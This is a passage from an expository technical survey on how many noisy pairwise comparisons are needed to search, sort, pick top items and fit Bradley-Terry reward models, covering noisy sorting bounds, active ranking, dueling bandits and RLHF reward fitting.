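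It is better to keep every possible place in the list, starting with the same probability for each. Each question is then about the item that splits the total probability in half. If an answer is wrong with probability p, it multiplies the probability of each place on the side it favours by 2(1 − p) and of each place on the other side by 2p. At p = 0.16, these factors are 1.68 and 0.32. A wrong answer makes the true place less probable without ruling it out, so later answers can correct the mistake.

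Burnashev and Zigangirov published a method of this kind in 1974. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023) describes it as a special case of Horstein's earlier scheme for sending messages over an unreliable line when the sender can see what arrives. The item's place is the message, which is log₂ n bits long for a list of n items, and each answer is one transmitted bit that gets flipped with probability p. Information theory limits what such a bit can convey to

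$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. An answer is worth a full bit if p = 0, 0.37 bits if p = 0.16, and 0.007 bits if p = 0.45.

By the bound that Gu and Xu quote for this method, the average number of answers is at most

$$\frac{\log_2 n + \log_2(1/\delta) + \log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}{I(p)}.$$

For 1,000 items, p = 0.16 and δ = 0.05, this is 46 comparisons, modestly fewer than 59. But requiring more certainty now adds to the number of comparisons in the search instead of multiplying it, which matters a great deal when sorting a whole list.

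Gu and Xu also found the exact cost of the search for long lists, up to corrections that become negligible as n grows:

$$(1-\delta)\frac{\log_2 n}{I(p)} + \frac{2\log_2(1/\delta)}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

The 2 appears because the new item has a neighbour on each side, and the search must confirm the item's order relative to both. The factor 1 − δ appears because a method allowed to fail with probability δ can use nearly all of that allowance by sometimes giving an arbitrary answer without asking for any comparisons, which lowers the average number of comparisons.

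The formula assumes the same flip rate throughout the list, but people find it harder to compare a new item with its near-equals than with the best or worst items. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, drop this assumption. They require only that the chance of one particular answer never falls along the list. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the chance that people prefer the new item to a list item meets this requirement when the list runs from best to worst. The task is then to find a place where that chance is within some tolerance of one half.

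Near-ties can make the Bayesian search drift among several almost equally good places without any of them collecting most of the probability. But Gretta and Price prove that, given slightly more than the minimum number of answers, a certain share of the places the search visits are good enough. A short second search among a sample of the visited places then finds a good one. In their tests, with a tolerance of 0.1, this method needed fewer answers than plain repetition for lists of 1,000 items or more. For a list of a billion items, plain repetition needed 2.3 times as many answers.

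A method whose number of comparisons grows more slowly with list length n can still need more comparisons in practice. Two older methods, by Karp and Kleinberg, beat repetition in theory because their number of comparisons grows slightly more slowly with n. But Gretta and Price estimate that the better of the two would need fewer comparisons than repetition only for lists longer than 10 to the power of 10¹¹, so repetition is a sensible choice for placing one more slogan in a list of fifty.

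### Sorting a whole list

A list of n items has n! possible orders, so identifying the right one takes log₂(n!) bits, which is close to n log₂ n for long lists. Good sorting methods need about that many comparisons when answers are always right. For 100 items the minimum is 525, far below the 4,950 needed to compare every pair.

When answers are noisy, repeating every comparison a fixed number of times is not enough. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2022) proves this for merge sort, a standard sorting method. Each comparison keeps the same chance of error however long the list is, so longer lists, which need more comparisons, end up with more errors. With a majority of five answers at p = 0.16, each result has a 3.2% chance of being wrong, so about 17 of the 525 comparisons would be wrong. The number of repeats has to grow in proportion to log n, which raises the total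 to the order of n log² n. For 100 items and a 5% risk of any mistake, that is 23 answers per comparison and about 12,000 in total, or a total of about 4,600 with the sequential test.

Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, gave tight bounds of order n log n for this problem, the same as without noise apart from the constant factor. Their method inserts the items one at a time, using a noisy binary search that fails with probability well below 1/n. Repeating each comparison until its answer is highly reliable would add a factor of log n, which this method avoids by requiring that reliability only of each search's final result.

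The constant factor matters to anyone paying annotators. Any method needs at least about n log₂ n / I(p) comparisons, because a ranking requires log₂(n!) bits and each answer gives at most I(p) bits. At p = 0.1 this bound is 1.88 n log₂ n. Wang and colleagues needed about twice that, 3.77 n log₂ n, with a method whose number of comparisons depends on the answers. When the number was fixed beforehand, they needed 6.21 n log₂ n.

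### The exact constant

Gu and Xu closed the gap. They prove that

$$\left(\frac{1}{I(p)} + \frac{1}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}\right) n\log_2 n$$

comparisons are both necessary and sufficient, again up to corrections that vanish in proportion as n grows, for a chance of error that shrinks to zero.

The term 1/I(p) accounts for the answers needed to get enough information to place the items, and the other term accounts for those needed to be certain about neighbours. The second term can be derived from the task of checking a finished ranking. There are n − 1 pairs of neighbours, and a mistake in any of them makes the ranking wrong, so each may be wrong with a probability of only about 1/n. The sequential test needs about log₂ n / ((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)) answers to reach that level for one pair, and multiplying by n gives the second part of the formula.

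| Flip rate p | Placing items | Certainty about neighbours | Total | Total with insertion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.88 | 0.39 | 2.28 | 2.67 |
| 0.16 | 2.73 | 0.61 | 3.35 | 3.96 |
| 0.45 | 138.4 | 34.5 | 172.9 | 207.5 |

These two numbers of comparisons add up because the same comparisons can't do both jobs. To prove this, Gu and Xu divide the true order into blocks of log₂ n consecutive items and consider an easier problem. In this problem, comparing two items from the same block reveals for certain that they belong together, and the items within a block don't have to be ordered. Solving it still requires finding nearly all the information in the full order, which takes about n log₂ n / I(p) comparisons between items from different blocks.

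Comparisons between blocks don't help order neighbours within a block. If two items are adjacent in the true order and every pair has the same flip rate, comparing either of them with a third item gives the same evidence whichever of the two is better, so only direct comparisons between them can show their order. No comparison is both within a block and between blocks, so the total number needed is the sum of the numbers needed for each kind.

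The algorithm that achieves the bound also keeps the two jobs apart. For a million items, log₂ n is about 20, and it runs as follows:

1. Pick about one item in 20 at random and sort these 50,000 carefully. They serve as markers, and there are too few of them to affect the total much.
2. Place each of the remaining items between two markers by noisy binary search, accepting an error rate of one in 20. This accounts for the placing cost.
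3. Sort the items between each pair of markers to a very high standard of certainty. These groups are small, with 20 items on average and almost never more than about 1,200, so the cost is mostly that of making sure of neighbours.
4. Compare the items at both ends of each group with the markers, remove any that are on the wrong side, and insert them again carefully. At most about 50,000 items need this, so it is cheap too.

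A method that only inserts items one by one cannot reach the same constant. Each insertion has to confirm the new item's order relative to two neighbours, which takes about 2n checks in total, although the finished list has only n − 1 neighbouring pairs. Some of the checks are on pairs that a later item will separate.

For 100 items at p = 0.16, the formula gives about 2,200 answers, about half the 4,600 that sequential repetition needs. But the formula describes the limit of very long lists, so it may be far off for 100 items. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* points out that the result also requires p to be bounded away from 0 and ½.

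The single flip rate is a bigger limitation for human judgments, because it makes the best and worst items in the list as easy to confuse as two neighbours. In a real list, distant items are easy to tell apart, so placing items roughly should take fewer comparisons than the formula implies, but being certain about the order of neighbours may take far more. If neighbours differ by 0.1 in latent score under Bradley-Terry, settling one of these pairs by direct comparison at δ = 0.05 takes up to 600 answers on average. The model also leaves out biases that annotators share, and it doesn't apply when a mixed population's majority preferences form a cycle, because there is then no true order to find.

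### When asking again does not help

So far, we have assumed that each repeat of a comparison has an independent chance of a right answer. But an annotator who misunderstands a technical term will make the same mistake each time, as will a language model judge that always gives the same output for the same input. Collecting only one answer per pair has a similar effect, since there are no repeat answers to correct a mistake.

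A permanent mistake can also spread to pairs that nobody compared. Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, study methods that treat each answer as final and skip any question whose answer follows from earlier ones. Quicksort, for example, picks an item at random, compares all the others with it, and then repeats this within the group judged better and the group judged worse. If a poor item is wrongly placed in the better group, it also ranks above every item in the worse group, including some that are better than it.

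When the error rate p is small, quicksort is expected to put close to twice as many pairs in the wrong order as asking about every pair once and accepting each answer. For 100 items, quicksort asks about 650 questions instead of 4,950, so doubling the errors may be acceptable. However, Gui and Shen's calculation assumes that two mistakes rarely interact, so it is only a rough guide when 16% of answers are wrong.

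If errors are persistent, even asking about every pair can't reliably recover the exact ranking. Only a direct comparison can distinguish two neighbours in the true order. That comparison is wrong with probability p, and repeating it gives the same answer. For 100 items at p = 0.16, the probability that all 99 of these comparisons are correct is about 3 in 100 million, and no method can recover a random order with higher probability.

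The goal must then be an approximate ranking. The usual measure is dislocation, the number of places between an item's position in the output and its true rank. If the true order is A, B, C, D, E and the output is B, C, D, E, A, then A has a dislocation of 4 and every other item has a dislocation of 1. The maximum dislocation is 4 and the total is 8.

Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, show how small these can be. They first prove that any method puts two items whose true ranks differ by d in the wrong order with a probability of at least

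$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2d-1}.$$

The exponent is the number of comparisons that would have to go wrong to make one order look like the other. These are the direct comparison between the two items and the comparisons of each with the d − 1 items between them. At p = 0.16, the bound is 9.5% for neighbours but about 1 in 8,000 for items three ranks apart. Some confusion between neighbours is therefore unavoidable, but large displacements can be rare.

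The expected total dislocation is at least (n/4) · p/(1 − p), which grows in proportion to n and is about 5 places for 100 items at p = 0.16. The maximum dislocation must also grow at least in proportion to log n for the guarantee to hold with high probability, because a long list has many chances for a rare large error.

Their algorithm, RiffleSort, matches both growth rates and runs in time proportional to n log n. Since repeating a comparison gives no new information, it gets independent evidence by comparing an item with several others whose rank is roughly known. It puts a random sample of about √n items into approximate order, then adds the rest in batches that each double the length of the list. After each batch, it re-sorts the list by comparing each item with others in a gradually shrinking window around it. Without this re-sorting, the dislocation would multiply with every batch.

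The guarantee requires an error rate p below 1/4 if p is the same for all pairs. If the rates vary and only an upper limit is known, that limit must be below 1/11, or about 9%. An error rate of 0.16 meets only the first condition, which doesn't fit human comparisons because their error rates vary between pairs.

The restriction to p < ¼ concerns speed. Braverman and Mossel had already shown that the most likely order, the one that contradicts the fewest answers, achieves the same growth rates for any p below ½. But Geissmann and colleagues calculate from that proof that, at p = 0.16, the running time could be as large as n raised to a power of more than 500,000. Whether a fast method exists for every p below ½ is still open.

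RiffleSort's guarantee is weak for lists of ordinary length. The constant in the proof allows an average dislocation of about 5 million places per item, which is more than is possible in a list of fewer than 10 million items. The algorithm may do far better in practice.

The persistent model assumes that mistakes on different pairs are independent, so comparing an item with other items helps to place it correctly. If judges share a taste for long answers, their mistakes are not independent. For example, if items are 0.1 apart in latent score and one gets an undeserved bonus of 1 for its length, it will rank about ten places too high. Comparing it with more items won't correct its rank, because it has the same advantage over all of them. Neither model of random errors covers an adversary who decides every close call, which a later section discusses.

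## When does choosing the next pair adaptively save comparisons?

The sorting methods in the last section choose their pairs adaptively, but the comparison counts given for them assume that every pair has the same flip rate. In practice, a few comparisons are enough to rule out a slogan that loses almost every time, while two slogans of nearly equal appeal may need hundreds. A passive design fixes its pairs beforehand, so it has to give every item the extra comparisons that only some items need. An active design chooses pairs using earlier results, so it can give the extra comparisons only to those items.

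### How active ranking works

The active ranking algorithm of Heckel and colleagues ranks items by Borda score, so it assumes no curve and no transitivity. Suppose the goal is to separate the k best of n items from the rest. Each round t goes as follows:

1. Compare every undecided item with an opponent drawn at random from all the other items, including those whose place is already clear. An item's estimated score is the share of these comparisons that it has won so far.
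2. Sort the undecided items by estimated score and compute the margin $\alpha_t$ given below.
3. Find the two undecided items on either side of the boundary, meaning the last one that would get into the top group and the first that would miss it. Put an item in the top group if its estimate is more than $4\alpha_t$ above that of the first to miss. Put it in the bottom group if its estimate is more than $4\alpha_t$ below that of the last to get in.
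4. Remove the items just placed and reduce the number of free places in the top group accordingly. Stop when no undecided items remain.

The margin is

$$\alpha_t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(125\,n\,\ln(1.12\,t)/\delta\big)}{t}}.$$

Opponents are chosen at random because an item's Borda score is defined as its chance of beating a random opponent. Each comparison is therefore like tossing a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the score. This turns ranking into a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines with unknown payouts to try next.

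With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate stays within $\alpha_t$ of the true score in every round. The n in the formula accounts for tracking n items at once, and the ln(1.12t) accounts for checking the results after every round. An item has to clear the boundary by four margins because its own estimate and the boundary item's estimate can each be off by one margin, and misidentifying the boundary item can add two more.

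### Active and passive costs

Number the items from highest Borda score to lowest, and let item i's gap $g_i$ be its distance from the far side of the boundary. For an item in the top group, the gap is its lead over item k + 1. For any other item, it is the amount by which the item trails item k. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the active algorithm needs about

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{g_i^2}$$

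comparisons. With only two items, the gap in Borda score is 1 − 2p, so this is the same dependence on the flip rate as in the test for a single pair.

Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, found the passive cost, which is of order

$$\frac{n\log n}{(\tau_k-\tau_{k+1})^2}.$$

Their method compares randomly chosen pairs and ranks the items by number of wins. It works for any set of comparison probabilities, and they prove that no passive method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if the data follow Bradley-Terry. In the formula, the gap at the boundary determines the number of comparisons for every item, even those far from the boundary.

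One example is finding the best of ten items whose Borda scores fall from 0.68 to 0.32 in steps of 0.04. The best item and the runner-up are 0.04 apart, so each contributes 1/0.04² = 625 to the adaptive total. The third item contributes 156, and the last only 8. The adaptive total is about 1,590, while the passive formula without its logarithm gives 10 × 625 = 6,250.

The savings depend on the goal and on how the scores are spread. The table leaves out constants and logarithms on both sides.

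| Goal and scores | Active | Passive | Passive ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten, scores 0.68, 0.64, …, 0.32 | 1,590 | 6,250 | 3.9 |
| Top five of the same ten | 1,830 | 6,250 | 3.4 |
| Complete order of the same ten | 6,250 | 6,250 | 1 |
| Best of ten, one score of 0.536 and nine of 0.496 | 6,250 | 6,250 | 1 |
| Best of 100, evenly spaced from 0.68 to 0.32 | 199,000 | 7,560,000 | 38 |

When all the winners have one score and all the losers have another, every item is equally close to the boundary, so there are no easy items on which to save comparisons. In the complete order of evenly spaced items, every item has a neighbour 0.04 away, so again none is easy. Active ranking helps with a complete order only if some neighbours are further apart than others.

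Adaptive choice saves the most comparisons when the task is to pick out a top group from many evenly spread items. If neighbouring scores differ by about 1/n, the number of comparisons needed grows like n² for active methods and n³ for passive ones, a saving of order n. Such spacing may be common. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2018) finds average gaps of about this size in professional tennis results, in an online survey about environmental proposals for New York City, and in judgments of which animated images display an emotion.

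### Why the savings can disappear in practice

The table omits large constants. With the margin above and δ = 0.05, the active algorithm would typically need about 320,000 comparisons to find the best of the ten items, about 200 times the 1,590 in the table. The passive theory is no tighter, since the number of comparisons that Shah and Wainwright prove sufficient is about 3,000 times the number they prove necessary.

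Much of this comes from loose bounds in the proofs. Heckel and colleagues tried a much smaller margin in a simulation with five items, and the error rate stayed within the allowed limit. With that margin, the active algorithm takes about 10,000 comparisons in the ten-item example. A passive design would need only 4,140 if the chance of winning rises in proportion to the difference in score, because comparing each of the 45 pairs 92 times and counting wins then finds the best item 95% of the time. For 100 items over the same range of scores, however, the same calculation gives roughly 1.8 million comparisons for the active algorithm and 4.3 million for the passive design.

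This comparison is somewhat unfair to the active algorithm, which determines from the data when it has enough answers. Someone using the passive design would have to know the gap in advance to tell that 92 repeats are enough. Still, at least for short lists, a cautious stopping rule can require more extra comparisons than the formula says adaptive selection saves.

*Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) compared active ranking with plain counting of wins on two datasets, using between 8 and 256 comparisons, and found almost no difference in the accuracy of the estimated Borda scores. Many pairs remained unresolved, and the active method was harder to run in parallel because each round has to wait for the previous one. The similar accuracy is to be expected with so few comparisons. With the margin from the proof, even 256 comparisons for each of ten items would separate only items whose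 scores differ by more than 0.86, so the active algorithm would behave almost like a passive one. The trial also measured the error over all scores, while active ranking leaves the scores of easy items imprecise by design.

### Does it help to assume a curve?

Heckel and colleagues prove that assuming the data follow a Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model saves at most a logarithmic factor in comparisons, apart from constants, as long as all comparison probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. This holds even though each answer under such a model carries information about items that were not in the comparison. Their lower bound also applies to algorithms that know the exact curve relating score differences to win probabilities.

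To see why, take an item that misses the top group by a gap of Δ. The algorithm must distinguish the actual situation from one in which this item alone is better by Δ and belongs in the group. Only comparisons involving the item have different probabilities in the two situations, and those differ by about Δ. Each such comparison gives evidence of order Δ², so ruling out the alternative takes on the order of 1/Δ² comparisons. Knowing the curve doesn't change this, because Bradley-Terry also allows one item's latent score to change while the others stay the same.

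Assuming a curve doesn't rule out the difficult cases either. Heckel and colleagues show that for any achievable set of Borda scores with probabilities away from 0 and 1, some Bradley-Terry model produces the same scores, and therefore the same sum of inverse squared gaps.

The condition on the probabilities is essential because the constant in the lower bound for Bradley-Terry shrinks as the probabilities are allowed closer to 0 and 1. The constant is 0.164 if all probabilities lie between 3/8 and 5/8, 0.07 if they lie between 1/4 and 3/4, and about 0.000008 if they lie between 0.01 and 0.99. In the last case, the bound no longer rules out large savings from choosing pairs adaptively.

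Sorting can save many comparisons when answers are almost deterministic. If the better item always wins, a knockout tournament finds the best of 100 items in 99 comparisons, while the sum of inverse squared gaps for the same problem is about 26,000. The active algorithm does badly because it pairs items with random opponents. The best and second-best items both beat the other 98, so their win rates differ only because of the match between them, which random pairing rarely produces.

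Heckel and colleagues ran simulations to find the best of ten items, comparing their own algorithm, active ranking, with two designed for more structured data. One of these is based on sorting and assumes Bradley-Terry, and the other, Beat the Mean, assumes a form of transitivity. When the data followed Bradley-Terry, active ranking needed the fewest comparisons unless some probabilities were very close to 1, when the other two did better. They then replaced a fraction of the comparison probabilities with random numbers between 0 and 1. Active ranking still found the item with the highest Borda score, but even after a slight departure from the model, the other two methods needed far more comparisons and often returned the wrong item.

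That experiment somewhat favours active ranking, since it defines the right answer as the item with the highest Borda score. When some probabilities are random, other definitions of the best item can give a different answer, and the other two methods have no guarantees about Borda scores. The experiment is still good evidence that an algorithm can fail badly when its assumptions are only slightly wrong.

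Knowing the curve can also reduce the number of comparisons by a constant factor, which the result above ignores but which matters on a limited budget. Under Bradley-Terry, comparing A with C and B with C helps to order A and B, and some choices of C are more informative than others. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, treat the choice of pairs as a game. A designer divides the comparisons among all pairs, and an opponent looks for the pair, with one item in the top k and one outside it, whose order is least certain from the data. The opponent has nine pairs to choose from when the goal is to find the best of ten items, and 25 when it is to find the top five.

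The solution of the game gives the most evidence that each comparison can provide against the most plausible wrong answer. Dividing ln(1/δ) by this amount gives the minimum average number of comparisons. Goldberger and Rudi's algorithm learns the best division of comparisons as the answers come in, and the average number it uses approaches this minimum, constants included, as δ shrinks to zero. The guarantee gives little information about how close the algorithm gets at an ordinary confidence level such as δ = 0.05.

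### When neighbours are easy to tell apart

An assumption about the order of the items can save many more comparisons than an assumption about the curve. Suppose there are 100 items and every pair has the same flip rate of 0.16. The Borda scores of neighbours then differ by only 0.007, and ranking all the items actively by these scores takes about 2.1 million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Comparing two neighbours directly takes far fewer comparisons than testing each against random opponents, because each direct comparison is right 84% of the time.

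Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, assume only that there is a true order and that the better item wins more than half the time in every pair. Let $\Delta_i$ be the distance from one half of item i's closest contest. Their algorithm finds the exact ranking in a number of comparisons of order

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}\left(\ln\ln\frac{1}{\Delta_i}+\ln\frac{n}{\delta}\right).$$

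In the example with 100 items, every $\Delta_i$ is 0.34, so the sum of the $1/\Delta_i^2$ is about 870. This explains the advantage of sorting in the last section. Sorting loses this advantage when neighbours are close. If the chance of winning rises in proportion to the difference in score, the better of two neighbours in the ten-item example wins 53.6% of the time, and the corresponding sum is about 7,700, compared with 6,250 for active ranking by Borda score.

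Ren and colleagues' algorithm inserts one item at a time into an ordered list, as Feige and colleagues' method does. The earlier method requires the smallest gap to be known beforehand, to set how often each comparison is repeated, whereas Ren and colleagues' algorithm starts with a guess about the gap. It then tries to insert the item by noisy binary search, going back a step when new answers suggest that the item is outside the current range. Each attempt ends with either a place for the item or "unsure". If the guess was too large, the attempt may well end with "unsure" but is unlikely to put the item in the wrong place. After an "unsure" result, the algorithm tries again with a smaller guess.

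Ren and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches up to a constant factor if strong stochastic transitivity holds and either δ is small enough or the gaps are not too unequal. The bound holds even when the data follow Bradley-Terry and the algorithm is designed to use that fact. It also applies when annotators see more than two items at once and pick their favourite, so in the worst case larger choice sets reduce the number of questions by at most a constant factor. Without strong stochastic transitivity, it is an open question whether a better algorithm exists.

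Direct comparisons can also help when only the top k items matter. Goldberger and Rudi describe SEEKS, an algorithm that picks an item close to the boundary and compares all undecided items with it. SEEKS accepts the clearly better items, drops the clearly worse ones, and repeats with the rest. It requires strong stochastic transitivity, and also that the advantage of x over z is at most the advantage of x over y plus that of y over z, where advantage is how far the comparison probability is from one half.

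### Finding a winner without a full order

Majority preferences may run in a circle, in which case the items have no true order. A weaker assumption is that one item, called the Condorcet winner, beats every other item more than half the time. The remaining items can beat each other in any pattern. The earlier example with groups of 40%, 35% and 25% has no Condorcet winner, because each of its three items loses to another.

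*The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) shows that confirming a Condorcet winner by comparing it with each rival can waste comparisons. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time and C 70% of the time, while C beats B 90% of the time. Confirming that A beats B takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 comparisons. But B also loses to C, and about 1/0.4² ≈ 6 comparisons between those two are enough to rule out B. Another 1/0.2² = 25 between A and C rule out C, leaving A as the only candidate. Active ranking by Borda score would need about 80,000 comparisons in this example, because A's score of 0.605 is so close to C's 0.600.

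The shortcut works only because a Condorcet winner is assumed to exist. Finding an opponent that clearly beats a given candidate also takes comparisons, and with many items this search can account for most of them. If only one of 100 items clearly beats a candidate, finding that item can take about 100 times as many comparisons as confirming the result. Saad and colleagues give an algorithm that matches whichever of the two approaches needs fewer comparisons, without knowing beforehand which one that is, and prove that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. Under strong stochastic transitivity there is no shortcut, because the Condorcet winner is the strongest opponent of every other item.

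### Accepting a few mistakes

Most of the comparisons needed to find a top group involve the items closest to its boundary, where mistakes usually matter least. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* therefore allows up to h wrong items in a top group of k. Its algorithm, Hamming-LUCB, compares n items until it can confidently place k − h of them above n − k − h others. The 2h items in between can go into either group.

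The relevant gap is now between the items ranked k − h and k + 1 + h. In the ten-item example, finding the exact top five takes about 1,830 comparisons. If one of the five may be wrong, the fourth item only has to be distinguishable from the seventh. The gap triples from 0.04 to 0.12, and the total falls to about 440.

When scores are spread evenly with gaps of about 1/n, allowing h mistakes reduces the number of comparisons needed from order n² to order n²/h. For example, finding the top 100 of 1,000 items with ten mistakes allowed takes on the order of 100,000 comparisons, compared with a million for an exact active ranking and a billion for an exact passive one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

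Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues tested this in a simulation that used the real Borda scores of the 263 proposals in the New York survey but artificially generated answers. The number of comparisons needed to find the top 35 proposals fell roughly in proportion to 1/h. Hamming-LUCB also needed far fewer comparisons than the earlier active ranking algorithm, even when that algorithm stopped as soon as it had enough items for an approximate answer.

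Hamming-LUCB can still waste comparisons when slightly more than 2h items are crowded around the boundary, because the gap it needs to resolve is then tiny. In the paper's example of this, identifying the clear cases and assigning the crowded items by coin toss takes far fewer comparisons.

Another way to relax the goal is to let the ranking put two items in the wrong order when they are nearly tied, say when the better one wins less than 55% of the time. Under strong stochastic transitivity and the condition on advantages that SEEKS uses, Ren and colleagues report that existing methods need on the order of n ln(n/δ) comparisons divided by the square of the tolerance (0.05 in this example), however close the near-ties are. They suggest running such a method alongside an exact one and returning whichever ranking is ready first. This takes at most about twice as many comparisons as the method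 that needs fewer.

### When poor items are costly to show

So far, we have counted every comparison equally, which is reasonable for paid annotators. But a news app can learn by showing readers two articles and recording which one they choose. Readers have a worse experience when both articles are poor, so it matters which pairs the app shows, not just how many.

This is the dueling bandits problem. In each round, the learner chooses two items and observes which one wins, and its aim is to keep down its regret, the total loss from not having shown the best item. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, give the usual definition. If i* is the best item, showing items i and j costs

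$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(M(i^*,i)-\tfrac12\right)+\left(M(i^*,j)-\tfrac12\right)\right].$$

Strong regret uses the larger of the two terms instead of this average, and weak regret uses the smaller. Suppose the best item beats B 60% of the time and C 90% of the time.

| Items shown | Average regret | Strong regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Best and C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
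| Best and B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Best and itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weak regret suits cases where people take the better of the two options, so the worse one does no harm, while strong regret suits cases where a single poor option spoils the result. Comparing an item with itself gives the learner no information, but the theory allows it so that the learner can commit to that item.

A simple strategy is to find the best item first and then show only that item. If there will be T rounds, the learner can set the failure probability of the search to δ = 1/T. A wrong choice adds at most 1 to the regret in each round, so the risk of a mistake adds at most T × 1/T = 1 to the expected regret. The rest of the regret comes from the search and can't exceed the number of comparisons the search makes. The learner has to know T in advance, though Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a later algorithm that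 avoids this by never splitting the rounds into a search phase and a phase that uses the result.

Near-ties increase regret less than they increase the number of comparisons. If the best item beats another with probability ½ + Δ, ruling the other out takes on the order of log T/Δ² comparisons, but each adds only about Δ to the regret, so the total regret is of order log T/Δ. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves a bound of this form, the sum of log T/Δ over all items other than the Condorcet winner, for a version of the problem in which each round can include more than two items. An earlier bound used the smallest gap for every item. With ten items, one 0.01 behind the winner and eight 0.4 behind, the new bound is of order 120 log T and the older one of order 1,000 log T.

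Busa-Fekete and colleagues saw no fundamental difference between strong and weak regret when T is known, since most algorithms first search for the best item in either case. The difference matters once the learner has a likely winner. It can then test the other items against that winner without adding weak regret, provided that item really is the best, but every such test adds strong regret. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) uses the same search routine for three goals. After the search, it stops if the goal is only to name the winner, keeps the winner in every pair to limit weak regret, and alternates between new searches and showing the winner against itself to limit strong regret.

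## How does a system generalise from comparisons, and which pairs teach it most?

The methods in the last two sections work on a fixed list of items. A system that must score unseen items describes each one by its features, which are numbers it can compute for any item, and learns how much weight to give each feature.

### Fitting a reward to features

Write φ(x,y) for the list of d features of answer y to prompt x. In the simplest model, the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top\varphi(x,y)$, where θ holds the d unknown weights. If z is the difference between the feature lists of two answers, Bradley-Terry gives the chance q that a person picks the first as

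$$q = \sigma(\theta^\top z).$$

Suppose each correct fact in an answer adds 0.5 to the reward and each spelling mistake subtracts 1. An answer with four more correct facts and one more spelling mistake than another has a reward 1 higher, so people pick it 73% of the time, even if nobody has compared these two answers before.

The system fits the weights as developers fit a reward model, by making the observed choices as probable as possible (maximum likelihood). If s numbers the comparisons, $z_s$ is the feature difference and $y_s$ is 1 when the person picked the first answer and 0 otherwise, the best weights satisfy

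$$\sum_s (y_s - q_s)\,z_s = 0.$$

Each comparison shifts the weights along $z_s$, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. If the model gave an answer a 73% chance of being picked, the shift is proportional to 0.27 when the person picks it and to 0.73, in the opposite direction, when the person rejects it. The likelihood has a single peak, so ordinary optimisation finds it. But if the answer with more facts won every time, a larger weight on facts would always fit better and the estimate would grow without limit, so developers usually add a penalty on large weights.

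### How large the error can be

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of this fit. Leaving out a small regularising term, their bound after n comparisons is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\Big(z_s^\top(\hat\theta-\theta)\Big)^2}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\,n}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{R}+e^{-R}},$$

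with probability at least 1 − δ. Here $\hat\theta$ is the estimate, C is a constant and R is the largest difference in reward that the model allows. The left-hand side is the typical error in the predicted difference between two answers, averaged over the pairs that people compared.

Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes about twice as many for the same error. The reward range matters more because it determines γ, the value of q(1 − q) for the most one-sided pair. γ is 0.105 if rewards differ by at most 2 and 0.018 if they differ by at most 4. Raising the maximum difference from 2 to 4 makes the bound nearly six times as large, so keeping the same guarantee takes 35 times as many comparisons. This is a worst case in which every pair is as one-sided as the model allows.

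The average on the left can also be small when the pairs cover a feature poorly. Suppose only 1% of pairs contain answers that differ in whether they cite sources. An error in the weight for citations then affects only 1% of the terms, so it can be ten times as large as an error in a weight that matters in every pair. If no pair differs in citations, the data provide no information about that weight, and the bound doesn't limit its error. This is a danger for RLHF because reinforcement learning can push a chatbot towards answers that differ from those in the training pairs in a feature the pairs covered poorly.

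The bound also assumes that the features capture everything people care about. If people value politeness and no feature reflects it, more comparisons won't correct the error.

### Volume removal and information gain

If each comparison takes time, the system should ask for the ones that teach it most. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) compares two rules for choosing questions when a robot learns by showing a person two movements. The robot keeps a belief, a probability for every possible θ. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each θ by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the total to 1. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so under both rules the robot plans only one question ahead.

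Volume removal looks at the belief before the rescaling and picks the question that is expected to remove the most probability. Let $\bar q$ be the chance of the first option averaged over the belief. The expected amount removed is

$$2\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q),$$

which is largest when the robot can't predict the answer. But two identical movements also split people 50 to 50. Either answer halves the probability of every θ, so the question removes half the total, the most that any question can remove. Rescaling then restores the belief exactly as it was. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options is always among the best by this rule.

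Information gain subtracts the person's own uncertainty from the robot's. With $h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ for the entropy of an answer, and $q_\theta$ for the chance that a person with weights θ picks the first option, the gain in bits is

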